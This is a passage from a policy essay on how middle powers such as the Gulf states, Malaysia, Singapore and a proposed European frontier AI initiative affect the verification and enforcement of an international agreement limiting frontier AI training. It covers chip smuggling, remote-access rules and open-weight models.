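The war with Iran has also put Gulf data centres at risk of attack. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Sources told Reuters that the UAE now expects to spread most of the campus across the country. Officials are also considering putting some of it underground and the most sensitive parts inside mountains.

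These are sensible precautions against missiles, but they would also make inspection harder. Inspectors would have more sites to visit, and satellite images would show less of each. The UAE would also have a good reason not to publish a list of locations, which most verification plans start with. An inspectorate could keep the list secret, though the Emirati government would have to trust every country whose nationals worked for the inspectorate.

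For now, hosting data centres poses little threat to an agreement if the United States supports it, but a large one otherwise. The Gulf states' incentive to host outside an agreement would be easiest to reverse while their campuses are mostly empty. Negotiators could offer these states some of the supervised data centres that an agreement would need. The states would then earn money from complying and lose it if the agreement collapsed.

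### Megaspeed and the estimates of diverted chips

Chinese companies can obtain restricted chips that have been re-exported to China, or rent the chips' computing power over the internet from data centres in third countries. The legal status of renting has been less clear than that of smuggling. Mustaffa calls renting a loophole, while the law firm Morrison Foerster says the US government's view of earlier rental arrangements is open to challenge.

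Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had entered China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one place, they could reach California's training-compute threshold in about three weeks, while 10,000 would take most of a year. Such a wide range is not much help in judging whether enforcement is working.

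The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought chips from Nvidia. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), American authorities opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. American and Singaporean officials also jointly inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive.

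The United States blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped supplying it. By then the company was at the centre of a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive, and members of Congress were asking why the Commerce Department had taken so long. The department also listed six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The investigation is still open, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

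The blacklist only restricts what these companies can buy. A separate American rule, in force since 19 November, deals with renting. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the two main parts:

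- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user is an American company or has an American parent.
- Anywhere in the world, chips need a licence if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get one.

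"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s. Regulators calculate a chip's score by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it is working with. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000.

At 40 per cent of top speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach California's threshold, so the limit is low enough to keep a Chinese developer from training a frontier model in one Malaysian data centre. The limit would be far too loose for a strict treaty, because the same chips would take only about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the point at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training.

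### What enforcement costs a trading hub

Singapore investigated Megaspeed in 2025, but said in November 2026 that it had "received limited information or assistance" from its American counterparts. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has since offered to help the United States check how companies use AI chips in Singapore (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). Wong also says that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go on to other countries, where these checks would miss them (CNA, *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*, 2026).

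Malaysia had required permits since July 2025 for American AI chips leaving the country, but its position on Megaspeed changed within days. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the company's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation. Two days later he said "I cannot see what law that we need to use" if the company was using the chips in its own data centres. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he was considering a new law that would make applicants declare who would operate a data centre, where it would be and how many AI chips it would hold.

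The next day his ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips. After the US blacklisted the seven companies, the ministry arranged for operators to be told not to host, rent space to or serve them. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba. If so, the chips may never have left Malaysia, and re-export permits would have made no difference.

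American export controls are not Malaysian or Singaporean law, so a company can break them without breaking any local rule. Singapore has had to use its own laws instead. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about where servers would end up. An international agreement would help, since each member would have to make the limits part of its domestic law.

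Enforcement is also expensive. Data centres and cloud computing made up 0.4 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in 2021 and 35 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled and that delays could last six months. YTL Power, whose data-centre business works with Nvidia, lost an eighth of its market value in a week. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen".

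Malaysia bears these burdens for an American policy that Washington applies unevenly. Before November 2026, the Commerce Department had added no companies to its blacklist for more than a year. Reuters reported in June that the department was holding off on blacklisting the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 others that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. Malaysian ministers could reasonably ask why their country should be stricter than the United States.

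Diverted chips would matter to an agreement mainly because inspectors would not know where they were. In the middle estimate, one year's smuggling would fill 14 hidden data centres of 10,000 chips each, about the smallest size that satellites can usually find. That would be a serious gap in a treaty with low limits, but probably a tolerable one if the aim was only to stop the very largest training runs. Rented chips are a smaller problem because inspectors can locate the data centre, check its electricity bills and question its owner, even if the chips are in Johor and the customer is in Shanghai.

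The American rule may therefore give some Chinese companies more reason to pay smugglers if they cannot rent chips abroad. A treaty should avoid this side effect, and could instead allow renting in registered data centres that record who uses the chips and for how much computing. Malaysia could then keep many of its Chinese customers and would have a reason to report competitors that avoided the register. The law Johari is considering would provide much of the information the register needs, although applicants would also have to name their customers.

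### Bridge powers and the European Frontier AI Initiative

A country can also weaken a limit on frontier AI by helping to create another developer. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey, proposes something close to this. It argues that countries such as Sweden have two bad options: depend on foreign models that another government can cut off, or limit their use of AI and fall behind.

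One proposal is for mid-sized economies, called "bridge powers", to pool computing power, energy, researchers and data to build frontier models together. A few countries would start the partnership, and others would join once the rules were working. Sweden could offer low-carbon electricity and skilled people, and other members could bring more chips or specialised data.

Until recently, a frontier training run needed a huge number of chips in one place. Distributed training lets data centres in different countries work on the same run, so no participating country would need a giant site. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown the newest techniques working at the scale of the largest models. If the techniques work at that scale, they will also make verification harder, because each site could be much smaller.

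France, Germany and the European Commission are planning the European Frontier AI Initiative, a non-profit organisation with public and private funding. Its founders want it to be the best funded of its kind in the world. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, endorsed it in *Frontier AI initiative*, written before a launch planned for early 2026. The think tank hopes that a laboratory without commercial pressure to release products could concentrate on making models more reliable. It would also like Canadian, Swiss and British partners to take part.

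Some governments prefer to back a national company. Chatham House gives France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere as examples and notes that such support need not rule out joint projects. Japan relies on American models but also funds Japanese-language models for its public services. Most such programmes aim to meet local needs rather than build the most advanced AI, and an agreement on severe risks could leave them unrestricted.

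Europe has about a tenth of the computing power of the United States, according to Hatz and colleagues. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a tenfold gap puts Europe about 20 months behind. This estimate understates the lag, since it assumes that the partnership could use as large a share of Europe's chips for one run as an American company uses of America's. Rising costs are another obstacle. CFG reports that the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year, so a budget that covered one in 2027 would cover about a twelfth of one in 2029.

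Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, says in *AI and a Case for European Confidence* that Europe has neither the appetite nor the investment for the race to build frontier AI, and that this is "not necessarily only a bad thing". She points out that Meta is spending about $125 billion on chips this year and still struggles to catch up. She would rather have European countries secure enough computing power to keep essential services running, and build a network of institutes and companies that test models and share warnings.

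### Another competitor or another government with a stake

The case against new developers is that, if preventing a disaster depends on the least careful developer, each new one adds to the risk that somebody will be careless. Each would also have investors, staff and ministers who wanted it to succeed, and they would lobby against any limit imposed just as it was catching up.

Supporters reply that a government with no developer of its own has no say in how models are trained. Hatz and colleagues argue that much of safety depends on choices made during training, such as rewarding honesty and not reinforcing bad behaviour. Buying access to an American model gives the buyer no influence over those choices. A partnership would also teach officials and researchers enough about frontier systems to inspect those built by others, and it would give its members something to concede in a negotiation.

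A project's good intentions at the start are weak evidence that it will be cautious later. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to put humanity's interests before financial return, and it is now one of the companies leading the AI race. Under the European plan, the Initiative would similarly hand promising projects to private investors once they were ready. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that a partnership would not favour safety "by default".

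A developer 20 months behind the leading American and Chinese developers would add little to the danger while they kept advancing, because they would reach any dangerous capability first. It would matter much more during a halt, when it could catch up. The American and Chinese governments would know this before signing an agreement, and the partnership's existence could be enough to deter them.

The founders could remove most of this problem by writing into the charter that the partnership would stop training above any limit that the United States and China both accepted and allowed others to verify. This condition would not restrict the partnership while the race continued. It would also strengthen the case for an agreement, since one signature would bind several governments. The condition would be harder to add later, once jobs and investments depended on the next model.

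### Open-weight release

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and change the model. Chatham House notes that such open-weight models help middle powers adapt AI to their own languages and avoid depending on one supplier. But nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them, and users can remove the developer's safeguards.

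An agreement can tolerate fewer holdouts if they publish their models' weights. Suppose ten countries stay outside a ban on dangerous models. Members can try to block access to models that these countries keep on their own servers, but once one country publishes a model's weights, that model is available everywhere, including inside members' borders. Chip controls then help only a little, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

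Starting from a published model also lowers the cost of becoming a developer, because a company pays only for further training. A threshold that counted only the company's own computing operations would miss most of the computation used to train the final model, so an agreement would have to count the original training too.

Middle powers have been training their own large AI models for years, at lower levels of capability. In 2023 a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives a total of about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is nearly four times what MIRI's draft treaty would allow, though Falcon is harmless by today's standards.

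Free models also make it harder to reward countries for joining. In the earlier example, the chance of detection needed to persuade a holdout to join fell from 53 to 33 per cent when members offered it access to their AI, worth $3 billion. If the holdout could get two-thirds of that value from models it downloaded, the offer would be worth only $1 billion, and the required chance of detection would rise to (10 − 2 − 1)/15, or 47 per cent.

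Middle powers can do little damage at present by releasing open-weight models, because the best ones come from China and anything a middle power released would usually be weaker. That would change if China joined an agreement and its developers stopped publishing their strongest models. A French or Emirati company that continued could quickly win their users around the world. Governments should agree on a common limit before then and base it on what a model can do, so that they could go on releasing the smaller models that serve their own languages and hospitals.
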